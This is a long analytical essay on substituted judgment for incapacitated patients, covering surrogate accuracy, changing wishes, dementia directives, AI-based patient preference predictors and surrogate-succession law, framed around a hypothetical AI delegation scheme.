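Views about the worst outcomes can also soften. *Elderly people's decisions about end-of-life medical treatment may change over time* summarizes research by Lockhart, Ditto, Danks and others on conditions such as coma, constant pain and the inability to reason or communicate. Between a quarter and a third of the people who first rated these conditions worse than death later rated them better than death.

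People may not notice when their treatment wishes change. Van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues followed thousands of Dutch people with advance directives for six years (*Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events*, 2018). After events such as an illness or a death in the family, about 97% said their wishes had stayed the same or grown stronger. But Ditto and Loftus asked 401 people over 65 about their treatment wishes, then had them recall those wishes a year later. About a third had changed their minds, and most of those didn't realize it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study questions accuracy of our memory, living wills*.

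The same problem may appear in the Dutch data. In the larger of two groups, no more than 1.6% said in any survey that their wishes had changed, yet 6% to 10% had altered their directive or written a new one. Some of those changes may have been routine updates. The respondents were also unusually committed, since only about 7% of the Dutch population has a directive. Research cited in *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury* found that people are more likely to change their minds about decisions they haven't put in a directive. Past wishes may therefore be the least reliable guide for the patients who most need substituted judgment.

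Some changes in a patient's wishes deserve more weight than others. Sharman (2011), in *Current negative mood encourages changes in end-of-life treatment decisions*, put people into a good or bad mood and asked what treatment they would want, then repeated this four weeks later. Those in a bad mood the second time changed more of their decisions and misremembered more of their earlier ones. A daughter would be right to discount a wish her father expressed only when he was in a bad mood. But a patient who changes her mind after learning that her cancer is incurable has a good reason. Murali and colleagues found that both emotional states and patients' understanding of their prognosis were linked to changes, and a simple count of changes doesn't distinguish between the two.

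### What this does to the accuracy figures

If patients don't always agree with themselves, it is unfair to expect surrogates to match them every time. Surrogates match about 68% of patients' answers. Suppose, purely for illustration, that patients asked again later would match 80% of their own earlier answers. The surrogates then achieve

68 / 80 = 85%

of what the patients themselves achieve. A living will faces the same limit, because it is in effect a prediction by the patient's earlier self.

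This may make surrogates look better than they are. On a question where guessing would be right half the time, surrogates do 18 points better than guessing and patients do 30 points better, so surrogates achieve only 60% of the patients' improvement.

Nor is 80% a strict ceiling. Imagine that each patient has a settled wish but gives the wrong answer 11% of the time because of mood or carelessness. Two answers from the same patient would then match in

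0.89² + 0.11² ≈ 0.80

or 80% of cases, but a surrogate who knew the settled wish would match 89% of the patient's answers. If the wish itself has changed, the surrogate needs to know about the change, and matching an old answer is no longer a success. The accuracy experiments can't tell these situations apart, because they usually ask each patient only once.

### Misjudging life with a disability

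People's wishes about living with a serious disability depend on what they think it would be like, and they often think it would be worse than it is. In 1994, Gerhart and colleagues asked emergency nurses, technicians and doctors to imagine surviving a severe spinal cord injury. Only 18% thought they would be glad to be alive, whereas 92% of people who had such injuries were glad.

Some of this gap may exist because people who found life unbearable had died or declined to take part. A 2005 study by Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues measured mood more directly by having 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people record how they felt on handheld computers several times a day for a week. The two groups' moods were about equally good, although the healthy people expected life on dialysis to be much less happy.

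Adaptation has limits. Lucas (2007) analyzed German and British surveys that followed people from before they became disabled, and found that long-term disability lowered life satisfaction, with little recovery over the following years. A man who fears that paralysis would make him less satisfied with his life may therefore be right, even if he overestimates how miserable he would be from hour to hour.

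Surrogates have to imagine these conditions too. Clayton and colleagues list a 2017 study in which surrogates were less accurate when they and the patient rated quality of life differently. A daughter who thinks life in a wheelchair would be terrible may wrongly predict that her father would refuse treatment. If he shared her view, she would predict his answer correctly, but both might be wrong about how he would feel in a wheelchair.

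This gives doctors some reason to be cautious about an old refusal based on fear of misery, but less reason if the refusal was based on something else. Someone might expect to be content with advanced dementia and still not want to live that way.

### The contented patient with dementia

In 1991, a medical student described Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed remarkably happy. She enjoyed her mystery novels, though her place in them jumped around at random, and she painted much the same picture again and again. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed her case in *Life's Dominion* (1993). Suppose that while still capable she had signed a document refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's, and that she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

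Dworkin thought the doctors should follow the document. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich or avoiding pain, from critical interests, which concern what makes a person's life as a whole good or bad. Margo still has experiential interests, but her critical interests still matter even though she no longer thinks about them, just as a man's wish to provide for his children still matters when he is unconscious. He also argued that the right to run one's own life includes deciding how it should end, and that only a later decision made with capacity can cancel an earlier one. He called this precedent autonomy.

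Dresser replied in 1995 in defense of Margo as she is now. Margo can no longer understand the reasons for the document or revise it, and she enjoys her life. The earlier Margo had never lived with dementia and might have badly misjudged it. Dresser also doubted that most people care as much as Dworkin assumed about giving their lives a consistent shape. Many take life as it comes and wouldn't think that a few happy years with dementia made their lives worse.

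Dworkin's strongest argument is that Margo's contentment doesn't answer her earlier objection. If she thought it degrading to live on without understanding her own life, her cheerfulness in that state doesn't show she was mistaken, because it is what she wanted to avoid. Dworkin compared her with a Jehovah's Witness who becomes temporarily deranged and begs for a blood transfusion. He thought giving the transfusion would violate the Witness's autonomy if the Witness would recover and be appalled at having received it.

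That comparison shows why Dresser's view is hard to dismiss. The Witness will recover and object, but Margo won't, so nobody will later be horrified if the doctors give her antibiotics. If they don't, a woman who was enjoying herself will die. Her earlier self has a claim, but it is strange to enforce it against the only Margo who can still gain or lose by the decision.

Phillips and Wendler accept that a drastic enough brain injury could in principle replace one person with another, but they think this is exceptionally rare. That makes it hard to dismiss the document on the grounds that Margo is no longer the person who signed it. The same argument would also leave her with no claim to the first Margo's savings or to visits from the first Margo's daughter.

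Agnieszka Jaworska argued in 1999 that many people with Alzheimer's can still value things as well as want them, and that both sides had overlooked this. Someone who values something thinks it is worth caring about and would think less of himself for neglecting it. She discussed Dr. B, a patient who wanted to help with a research project because he thought it important, and who looked down on the games at his day center. He couldn't have planned a research project or seen his life as a whole, but he still had values, and other people could help him act on them. On this view, his present values have the kind of authority that Dworkin reserved for the earlier self.

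Jaworska's account fits many patients better than either of the others, but it doesn't settle Margo's case. Somebody has to decide whether she values her painting or merely enjoys it, and she may not be able to say. Late in the disease, patients may lose the ability to value anything, which again leaves a choice between the earlier person's values and the later person's pleasures. A defender of Dworkin could also object that a value is less trustworthy if its holder can no longer compare it with the other things she once cared about. Jaworska's best answer is that healthy people seldom make that comparison either, and they are still allowed to decide for themselves.

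The law on this differs between countries. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, an advance refusal isn't valid if the person has since done something clearly inconsistent with it, so Margo's later behavior might count. The Dutch Supreme Court gave more weight to the patient's earlier wishes in 2020, when it ruled that doctors may carry out a written request for euthanasia from a patient whose advanced dementia prevents her from confirming it.

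A patient can reduce the uncertainty by saying what should happen if she seems happy. Without that, a reader can't tell whether the earlier Margo had thought about being content and rejected it, or had pictured only suffering. The evidence on adaptation is a reason to ask the patient about this before she signs.

### Ulysses contracts

Some psychiatric patients arrange in advance for their later objections to be overruled. A woman with bipolar disorder may know that during a manic episode she will feel wonderful, refuse treatment and spend all her money. While well, she writes that her doctors should admit and treat her the next time certain signs appear, whatever she says then. This is called a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas when he heard the Sirens.

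Gergel and colleagues reported in 2021 that 82% of 565 people in Britain with bipolar disorder favored such directives. Most of those in favor explained that their thinking becomes distorted when they are ill. They had already been through such episodes, whereas most people who write dementia directives are imagining a state they have never experienced.

The woman also recovers, and can then decide whether the doctors did what she wanted and change the document if they didn't. If she approves after every episode, her doctors have good evidence that she is bound by her own considered wishes. Margo never gets that chance, so her directive has much less to support it, even if its wording is just as firm.

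The contract may still bind the wrong self. She may have good reasons to refuse a drug during an episode, for example because it has started to damage her kidneys. A sensible contract therefore names the signs that activate it, covers only certain treatments and expires unless she renews it. These limits are possible because she can describe in advance the change she wants to guard against.

### Tomorrow's self as delegate

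In the delegation scheme, Ruth does the opposite and hands authority to the person she will be tomorrow. If each later Ruth does the same, small changes can add up to one that the first Ruth would have rejected, even though each step seems safe because people change so little overnight.

Suppose Ruth visits her difficult sister every Sunday because she believes that people shouldn't abandon their families. Each day she cares about this slightly less. On any given day, the change is too small to make her distrust the Ruth of the next day. But after ten years, she has long since stopped calling her sister and is at peace with it, which would appall the Ruth who visited every Sunday.

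She might be right to be appalled, because Ruth may have grown selfish. But Ruth may instead have realized that her sister had always treated her cruelly, and that she herself had stayed out of guilt. In either case, Ruth would be just as content and would have become so through the same small steps.

Under medical ethics, the later Ruth's values would mostly prevail. Phillips and Wendler's rule is to follow a person's most recent values, provided she was capable when she held them. Dworkin would agree, since he defended Margo's earlier wishes only because she was no longer capable of deciding to replace them. A capacity assessment wouldn't help the earlier Ruth either, since she could become selfish and still easily pass it.

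But medicine defers to the later person because it is her life, not because anyone has established that she is wiser. That reason is enough for a decision about her own treatment. In the AI scheme, her verdict would affect far more than her own life, so it matters whether her values have improved.

Ruth could borrow from Ulysses contracts and list changes that would disqualify a delegate, such as becoming indifferent to cruelty, but the list would catch only changes she can foresee and describe. She could also ask M to describe the woman she would be in ten years, and reject any chain that led to someone she disliked. But people judge unfamiliar lives badly, as the emergency workers did, so she might reject a wiser self out of fear. Asking the later Ruth whether she is happy with how she turned out wouldn't settle the question either, since people can adapt to a loss and stop noticing it.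 Doctors and philosophers have no agreed test for telling growth from loss in someone who is still capable, and Ruth would need one that worked on people far less familiar than a patient.

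## Letting a machine predict the patient

Even when a family agrees on which version of a patient they are speaking for, someone still has to work out what that person would choose. Since 2007, some researchers have argued that software could do this at least as well as relatives. Such software, called a patient preference predictor, uses statistics or AI to estimate what treatment a patient would want.

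### A rule built from public opinion

The first predictor hardly needed a computer, because the surveys Shalowitz and colleagues found on what Americans want when they are seriously ill showed a fairly simple pattern. Most people want treatment if it would return them to a state they find acceptable, and refuse it otherwise. Most also think that being permanently unable to reason, remember or communicate is no better than death. In one national survey of 1,311 adults, 75% said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. But many people would accept life-saving treatment for even a 1% chance of an acceptable outcome.

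The researchers turned this into a rule. It predicts that a patient would want treatment if the treatment has at least a 1% chance of leaving him able to reason, remember and communicate. Otherwise, it predicts that he would refuse.

In scenarios from the surrogate accuracy studies, the rule correctly predicted patients' answers 78.5% of the time, compared with 78.4% for surrogates. The rule does not use the patient's age, religion, or anything the patient ever said.

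The tie is less impressive because the scenarios were fairly easy. The researchers left out any that didn't involve life-saving treatment or that described a state of health the surveys hadn't covered. Many of the rest concerned familiar matters, such as coma or the patient's current health. That is probably why surrogates scored 78% on this set instead of their usual 68%.

The 1% threshold also got little testing. Many scenarios gave no numbers, only words such as "unlikely", so the researchers had the rule predict refusal whenever a scenario described the outlook in negative terms. The version that matched the surrogates was therefore closer to "people want treatment when the prospects sound good". For the father in the coma, whose doctors think he is unlikely to wake, that version would predict refusal. But "unlikely" could easily mean a 5% chance of a good recovery, and then the rule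 as stated would predict that he wants the ventilator.

### Why the rule can match a spouse

As with the clot-dissolving drug, always predicting the majority's choice scores well when most people agree. If 80% of patients would refuse a treatment, a rule that always predicts refusal is right 80% of the time. Spouses can beat this rule only by recognizing some of the patients who want the treatment without misjudging as many who would refuse it.

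Say they recognize 60% of the patients who want it. To match the rule, they must also be right about a share a of those who would refuse, where

0.8a + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.8

which gives a = 85%. If they wrongly predict acceptance for more than 15% of the patients who would refuse, they do worse than the rule, even though they know things about those patients that the rule ignores.

Such mistakes are more likely when surrogates project their own wishes onto the patient, which a rule cannot do because it has no wishes. Psychiatric News's *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) describes a study in which surrogates' own values, and their assumptions about life with dementia, seemed to influence what they recommended.

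The majority pattern also appears outside the United States. *Older adults’ medical preferences for the end of life* found that most older people in Switzerland wanted resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped, but would forgo life-prolonging treatment if there was a high risk of permanent mental incapacity.

The rule's weakness is that it is wrong about everyone in the minority. A daughter whose father always wanted doctors to try everything may get him right where the rule can't, so the two predictions could be more useful together. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree in about two-thirds of cases, and when they agreed they would be right

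(0.785 × 0.784) / (0.785 × 0.784 + 0.215 × 0.216) ≈ 0.93

or 93% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because a patient with unusual wishes is hard for both to predict. When they disagree, the scores don't show which to believe, but the doctors would at least know that they should ask the daughter more questions.

### From surveys to machine learning

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more detailed predictor. As Funer and Hempeler (2026) explain in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, a large survey would collect people's treatment preferences for various situations, along with their age, religion, health, values and relevant experiences. Software would then estimate an incapacitated patient's wishes from the answers of similar people.

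Rid and Wendler suggested three ways of using the estimate. It could help doctors and relatives discuss the decision. It could be a "weak default", which doctors follow unless the surrogate objects, or a "strong default", which they follow unless there is a compelling reason to think it conflicts with the patient's values. The choice matters because a strong default comes close to letting the software decide.

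Georg Starke and colleagues built the first version that used machine learning, in which software finds patterns in examples instead of following rules people wrote. They tried to predict whether each of 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of older people would want CPR if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic facts, such as age and sex. Another used information that hospital records would probably contain, and a third also used personal values, such as how much the person minded being a burden.

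The Institute of the History and Ethics in Medicine's *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports that all three of its models predicted participants' preferences better than the participants' partners did, with the best model reaching 70.6% accuracy. The researchers repeatedly trained each model on four-fifths of the data and tested it on the rest, so they never tested a model on people whose answers it had learned from.

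Code & Cure's *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, a podcast about the study, puts the partners' accuracy at around 58% and mentions that many of them answered "I don't know". If 15% did, and the researchers counted those answers as wrong, the partners who gave an answer would have been right 68% of the time (58 ÷ 85). Most of the best model's advantage would then come from always giving an answer.

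The models can also be compared with the simplest possible guess, which is to predict "yes" for everyone. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences* (Meier, Vilpert and colleagues, 2023) reports that 65.2% of 1,469 older Swiss people wanted resuscitation. This sample came from the same survey program as the one used to test the models, but it was a different sample, so the comparison is rough. If the proportion was similar, always guessing "yes" would have been right about 65% of the time. The best model would have improved on that by about five points out of a possible 35, and the partners would have done worse than it. The demographic model, whose accuracy the podcast gives only as "above 60%", may not have beaten it either.

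Meier, Vilpert and colleagues also found that people who overestimated how many patients survive CPR were more likely to want it. A predictor trained on such answers learns people's mistakes along with their wishes. It could correctly predict that a man would have said yes to CPR, even though he would have said no if a doctor had told him the odds. His wife can at least hear the odds and consider how he would have reacted.

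A predictor could help relatives who know they are unsure, but those who are confident and wrong may never consult it. Meier and colleagues found that among the Swiss respondents who believed they knew their partner's wishes, error rates ranged from 7.3% on the importance of living without pain to 42% on choosing where to die.

### A predictor for one person

In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed predicting a patient's preferences from personal material that a population survey can't contain, such as what she wrote to her sister. They would start with a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which learns from a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. They would then fine-tune it, meaning train it further, on a smaller collection of text by or about the patient. This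 could include emails, medical records, questionnaire answers, and choices from a game that makes people trade one outcome against another.

Doctors could then ask this "digital psychological twin" about treatment. Earp and colleagues also want it to predict how sure the patient would be and how she would want the decision made, including how much say her family should have.

In their example, a 26-year-old woman is in a persistent vegetative state, and her husband and parents disagree about what she would want. A population predictor might find that most similar young women would refuse further tube feeding, while the personalized one might find from her own writing that she would want it continued.

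Earp and colleagues set a low standard for the tool. They describe surrogates' accuracy as around chance, and reason that a predictor would only have to do somewhat better to be useful. But surrogates are right about two-thirds of the time, and the 2007 rule matched them on easy scenarios without any personal data. A personalized predictor ought to beat the majority's answer to justify reading the patient's emails.

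Tests of whether language models can learn one person's preferences have had mixed results. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng found that GPT-4 predicted choices between treatments with 70.5% accuracy. In another experiment, its accuracy rose from 53% after five sample questions to 64% after ten, then leveled off.

These results may not carry over to real patients. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, an earlier report from the same group, used 50 synthetic patients derived from real people's choices about cancer care. Each synthetic patient chose 48 times between two treatments that differed in survival, health limitations and cost. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, a later project by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, notes that accuracy of about 70% comes from data in which people had similar preferences, and that it remains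 unclear whether language models can predict the preferences of people who differ from one another. A personalized predictor needs that ability, because there is little to learn about an individual if everyone wants much the same thing.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested this more directly, using individual people's judgments about which patient should receive a kidney. Seeing 20 examples of a person's choices barely improved language models' predictions of their other choices, but a small conventional model fitted to the same examples was right 82% of the time. The examples therefore contained enough information to predict the person's choices fairly well, but the language models failed to use it.

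A predictor trained on medical dilemmas reportedly did about as well in a 2026 test, with 81.7% accuracy, but the test involved only 12 patient-surrogate pairs. To see how little that settles, suppose the predictor's accuracy varies from patient to patient with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The standard error of an average over 12 patients is then

15 / √12 ≈ 4.3

points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 72% to 91%. The predictor could be barely better than the Munich model or far better than any family. Twelve people are also unlikely to include many with unusual wishes, who are the hardest to predict.

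| Predictor | What it predicted | Accuracy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule from public opinion | Whether patients wanted life-saving treatment | 78.5% | Surrogates: 78.4% |
| Best Munich model | Whether older Swiss people wanted CPR | 70.6% | Partners: about 58%. Always "yes": about 65% in a similar sample |
| GPT-4 | Which of two treatments a patient would choose | 70.5% | Random guessing: 50% |
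| Small model fitted to one person | Who should receive a kidney | 82% | Language models gained little from the same examples |

These scores can't rank the predictors, because some of the questions were much easier than others.

### Simulations of people in general

Park and colleagues tried to simulate people's answers on a much wider range of subjects. They interviewed people, gave each transcript to a language model, and had the model answer survey questions as that person would. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* cites this work as showing an accuracy of about 85%, close to how consistently people repeat their own answers two weeks later.

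That description makes the simulations sound better than they were, because the 85% is a ratio. The simulations matched people's answers 85% as accurately as people matched their own answers two weeks later. If people repeat 80% of their answers, for example, the simulations get

0.85 × 80% = 68%

right. By coincidence, this is the average accuracy of surrogates. The simulations' task was harder in one way, since survey questions often have more than two possible answers. It was easier in another, because each person had just given a long interview, which few patients will have done before losing capacity.

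In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) doubts that a fine-tuned predictor would do as well. The model in Park's study could use the full text of the interview when it answered. Fine-tuning would instead spread years of messages through the model's internal settings, where details can get lost. This is a reasonable guess, but only a direct comparison could confirm it.

Checking predictions for real patients is harder still. *The Enduring Promise* points out that a patient who dies can't say whether the decision was right, and one who recovers may answer differently than she would have before. *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live* describes a project at Harborview, a hospital in Seattle, that can verify a prediction only if the patient survives and later confirms it. If doctors ever acted on the predictions, this check would reveal when patients got treatment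 they didn't want, but not when patients died because the software wrongly predicted they would refuse it.

### How people and models respond

A doctor could also tell a language model what the patient values, so that it has less to infer. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) tested four models this way. For each case, the model had to recommend a treatment, rate how aggressive the treatment was from 1 to 5, and report whether the patient's values had influenced the recommendation. The models responded to stated values, but unevenly.

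A model's rating is better evidence of whether it used a patient's wishes than its report is. The report can cite a patient's wish to avoid machines even when that wish had no effect on the model's recommendation of a ventilator. A doctor could check by changing the stated wish and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

People seem to want AI to help with medical decisions, but not to make them. In *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, about 20 members of patient and family advisory councils rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They agreed that AI has a role in health care (4.29), but strongly rejected letting it make treatment decisions on its own (1.38). The group was small, highly educated and almost entirely white. Still, their answers fit with those of the experienced surrogates who wanted to keep the final say.

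A team in Singapore is now developing the personalized predictor to work more like an adviser. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes it as a "patient co-pilot" that learns from a person's answers to scenarios, suggests treatments, and shows which values led to each suggestion. The team reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype, but not how many people took part.

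Agreement is hard to interpret for choices like these. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), Sim, Foong and colleagues describe advance care planning as involving "high subjectivity decisions". Often the only right answer is the patient's own, and she may not have one until somebody asks. If a tool helps her form a preference and then matches it, some of the agreement may reflect the tool's influence on her. To rule this out, researchers could record each person's answer before showing them the tool's suggestion.

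### Group traits and respect for the person

Many critics think that predicting a man's wishes from his age and religion fails to respect him, even if the prediction is right. Earp and colleagues describe the strictest version of this view, which holds that a decision for him should use only the reasons, values and evidence he would have used himself. For example, he might refuse a ventilator because of how his brother died, not because he is a man over 70.

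*The Enduring Promise* replies that a prediction can be useful even when nobody knows why the patient would want what it predicts. If Grandpa wouldn't want treatment with less than a 25% chance of full recovery, knowing that helps his family respect his autonomy. A language model could also cite evidence for people to check, such as an email in which the patient described a friend's father who couldn't communicate after a stroke and said he would never want to live like that himself.

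Relatives face much the same objection. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, distinguishes two ideas of autonomy. If autonomy means that patients must understand the options and decide for themselves, neither software nor a relative can provide it. If it means that decisions should fit what patients care about, a more accurate prediction helps, whether it comes from a relative or from software.

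Patients could also settle the matter themselves by stating in an advance directive whether they want a surrogate or the predictor to decide, as Shalowitz and colleagues suggested. A woman whose children always quarrel might sensibly choose the predictor, and her doctors would respect her by following it. Without her consent, the objection is a good reason not to make the predictor's answer a strong default, but a much weaker reason to keep the answer from her family.

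### Whether a prediction can count as a choice

Even if you know for certain that a friend would lend you $50, you can't take it from her wallet without asking. Funer and Hempeler make a similar point about patients, drawing on the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who called advance directives "performative, not merely evidentiary". A patient who signs a directive is making a decision as well as giving evidence of what she wants, and a forecast of that decision doesn't have the same authority.

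Earp and colleagues largely accept this objection. They would use a predictor when the patient has left no clear instructions, and Funer and Hempeler agree that it might be useful then. The software's estimate is a guess, as a relative's is, and both rank below the patient's stated wishes. The objection is therefore a reason to prefer directives to predictors, but not to prefer a relative's guess to the software's.

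Unlike the software, an appointed surrogate has her role because the patient decided to give it to her. If the father had named his daughter, his doctors would have a reason to follow her that doesn't depend on how well she predicts what he would want.

The best time to use a predictor may be before the patient loses capacity. *The Enduring Promise* mentions a suggestion that the software could draft an advance directive for the patient to correct and approve. The approved answers would then be her own decisions. But people tend to accept answers already filled in on a form, as the Chinese cancer patients did when a goal of care was ticked in advance. A careful version would therefore ask for her answer first and then show the prediction, especially where the two differ.

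### Unnecessary or unhelpful

Marchegiani argues that a personalized predictor fails whether or not the patient's records show what she wanted. If they do, people can read the evidence themselves. Otherwise, the model fills the gap with patterns from other people's writing, though the result still looks personal.

Marchegiani gives the example of Alice, who is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash and would be completely paralyzed if she survived. A month earlier, she wrote to a close friend that she could think of nothing worse than being paralyzed with severe brain damage and hooked up to a machine. The model predicts that she would refuse life support, but her family would learn more from reading the message, which shows when she wrote it, to whom, and how seriously.

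Now suppose Alice never wrote anything relevant. The model may still answer that she wants life support, and nobody can tell from the answer that it isn't based on her views. An answer in her own writing style would be worse, because her family might feel they were hearing from her.

In a more realistic case, the evidence is mixed. Suppose Alice belonged for years to a church that considers it a sin to withdraw life support from paralyzed people, and she often repeated that view. Recently she told a friend that she had begun to doubt it, but she hid her doubts from her family. A model trained on all her messages would tend to reproduce the view she expressed most often, even if she no longer held it.

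Marchegiani would use AI to search the patient's messages and show relevant passages word for word, with dates and sources, grouped by whether they support or oppose treatment. The family and doctors would then weigh them. This system would be easier to check and would more often return no passages when the messages contain nothing relevant.

This is a good argument against software that hides the evidence for its answers, but it is less convincing against prediction in general because it leaves out cases where many weak clues add up. In the kidney experiment, no single one of a person's 20 choices gave the answer to the next, but a simple model using all 20 predicted it 82% of the time. Reading the choices one by one might not have revealed the pattern. A daughter does something similar when she works out her father's view from many small remarks.

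The search tool also has to make inferences. Marchegiani's sample output lists Alice's signing up as an organ donor as evidence that she may not have wanted life-sustaining treatment. But people can want to donate their organs after death and still want doctors to do everything to keep them alive. The tool has to guess what Alice meant when it decides which facts are relevant and which side they support, though her family can at least see that guess and reject it.

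The tool can also compromise privacy, as Marchegiani acknowledges. A search for Alice's views on life support could show her parents the doubts she had hidden from them. A neutral person bound by confidentiality could read the results first, but would then have to decide which parts of the evidence her family should see.

### Gaps and bias in the records

Even plentiful medical records can mislead, because they show what doctors ordered, which may not be what the patient wanted. A model trained on them could learn the hospital's habits and present them as the patient's wishes.

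Social media has a different problem, since people post what they want others to see. *The Enduring Promise* replies that people also present polished versions of themselves when they discuss future care, for instance by stressing family or religion. That is true, and a reason to distrust both kinds of evidence. Its better suggestions are to rely on interviews and questionnaires where possible, and to let people exclude sources they think misrepresent them.

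Other errors come from the data on everyone else. The German survey warns that AI would work less well for patients whose wishes are unusual for their age or sex, and for groups such as migrants who are poorly represented in the training data. An average score can hide this. A predictor that is right 74% of the time for nine-tenths of patients and 40% of the time for the remaining tenth has an overall accuracy of

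0.9 × 74% + 0.1 × 40% = 70.6%

which is the same as the best Munich model's. (The split is invented.) For the smaller group, the predictor would be worse than tossing a coin.

More data on the smaller group would help, but not for a patient who is unusual within every group. His daughter may predict no better than other people's daughters, but she probably knows that he is unusual. The software can't account for that unless something in his records shows it. Developers should therefore publish accuracy for each group and for people who disagree with the majority, and have the software give no prediction when it has too little information.

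### Questions no patient has answered

In the delegation scheme, M has to predict Ruth's later delegates, as these tools try to predict patients. The 2007 rule is encouraging in one respect, because even a crude rule can predict widely shared wants, and the scheme relies on those where it can.

But Shalowitz and colleagues could test their rule only on states of health that earlier surveys had covered. M would also face questions that nobody has asked yet, such as the one about alien life. For that question, M would have no majority answer to use and no emails from Ruth on the subject.

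M could then fail as the model of Alice did when her messages contained nothing relevant. It might give the answer of a typical person today, in words that sound like Ruth. Ruth would find this especially hard to notice because the delegates are supposed to learn things she doesn't know. If the answer surprised her, she couldn't tell whether M had correctly predicted a wiser person's answer or made a mistake.

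The kidney experiment comes somewhat closer to what M needs, because the fitted model predicted choices it hadn't seen, but those choices had the same structure as the examples. Learning how someone weighs one kidney patient against another doesn't show how they would respond to a consideration they have never encountered.

These results don't put a limit on what M could do. GPT-4 is several generations old, and M is supposed to reason about what will happen to Ruth, not imitate her messages. M also only has to make abstract predictions about distant people. But the tests of patient preference predictors mostly cover choices between two treatments, and the broader simulations cover ordinary survey questions, so neither estimates accuracy on questions that are new to both the person and the machine.

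M's predictions also have less authority than a real delegate's choice. Ruth can authorize M in advance to act on what her delegates would conclude, but her consent wouldn't cover a wrong prediction.

Researchers could test a modest version of M's task with living people, who can give their own answers. They could interview volunteers now and wait for a new kind of treatment that nobody discussed in the interviews. A predictor given only the old interviews and the facts about the treatment would then forecast each person's decision. If it forecast accurately for people who disagreed with the majority, that would be better evidence for M than another high score on CPR.

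## What happens when delegates choose further delegates

Suppose the father had formally appointed his daughter, and six months into his coma she falls ill herself. She trusts her husband and wants him to take over. Under English law she can't arrange that, and in some American states she can do it only if her father gave permission in advance. The delegation scheme, by contrast, requires every delegate to choose another delegate. Ruth picks H1, H1 picks H2, and M follows the choices through thousands of people Ruth never considered.

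### Why medicine mostly stops at one link

Section 10(8) of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* prevents a patient from giving an attorney the power to appoint a substitute or successor. The patient can name replacements in the original document, and they step in if the attorney dies, gives up the role, loses capacity or divorces the patient.

According to Mental Health Law Online's *Re Goodwin* (2013), a power of attorney named replacement attorneys and also told an attorney to "make every effort" to find others if she died or lost capacity, so that somebody would always hold the power. A judge struck out the instruction at the request of the Public Guardian, the official who oversees these documents. The worry behind the instruction was reasonable, since everyone a patient names may die before the patient does.

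Under English law, a court can appoint a deputy to decide for the patient, and can choose the deputy's successors at the same time. But a deputy can't refuse life-sustaining treatment, whereas an attorney chosen by the patient can if the document appointing them expressly allows it.

Some American states let a surrogate delegate her powers to someone else if the patient agreed to it. In Michigan, an appointed surrogate may not do so "without prior authorization by the patient", under the Michigan Legislature's *Estates and Protected Individuals Code* (1998). Missouri has a similar rule in *Mo. Rev. Stat. § 404.865* (1991), which requires explicit permission in the document that appoints the surrogate. England doesn't allow such delegation even with the patient's explicit permission.

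The *Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act (2023)*, a model law drafted by the Uniform Law Commission for American states to adopt, lets a patient name alternates but doesn't give the surrogate the power to choose a successor. Utah was the second state to enact it, after Delaware, according to Medical Futility's *Utah Enacts Revised Uniform Health Care Decisions Act* (2025).

If nobody the patient appointed is available, the model law provides a list of default surrogates, starting with anyone the patient has informally identified, then the spouse, then adult children and parents. Every place on the list depends on a person's relationship with the patient, so the daughter's trust in her husband wouldn't count. He would probably qualify only near the bottom, as someone who had shown the father special care and knew his values.

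This is probably because the father's choice shows that he trusted his agent to decide for him, but not necessarily to choose someone else to do so. The rules for money can be looser. Some states let people authorize the agent who manages their property to name a successor, perhaps because an agent who misspends money can often be made to repay it.

### How others can challenge a surrogate

Under the model law, a patient can revoke her choice of proxy by any act that clearly shows she means to, unless a court or the required clinicians have found that she lacks the capacity to do so. The drafters give the example of a patient who can't follow a complex medical decision but knows she has fallen out with the sister she appointed. Under English law, a patient also needs capacity to revoke a power of attorney.

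The model law sets a lower standard for rejecting a default surrogate. A patient who lacks capacity can do it with words or gestures, as long as her wish is clear. She doesn't have to understand the treatment or explain what is wrong with the surrogate. The drafters reason that people who lack capacity may still feel strongly that they don't want a particular person deciding for them.

She can also object to the finding that she lacks capacity. This generally suspends the surrogate's authority until a second clinician or a court confirms the finding. If she asks for life-sustaining treatment, a second clinician's agreement isn't enough to withhold it. The drafters didn't want anyone to remove life support over a patient's present opposition without a court hearing.

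Clinicians can challenge surrogates too. If a default surrogate can't or won't do the job, the doctor can turn to the next person on the list, and the drafters suggest consulting the hospital's ethics committee if it has one. But the doctor can't simply pick the surrogate, although a minority of states allow this. Surrogates are partly meant to act as a check on doctors, and the Uniform Law Commission points out that doctors with a free choice could pick someone who agreed with them.

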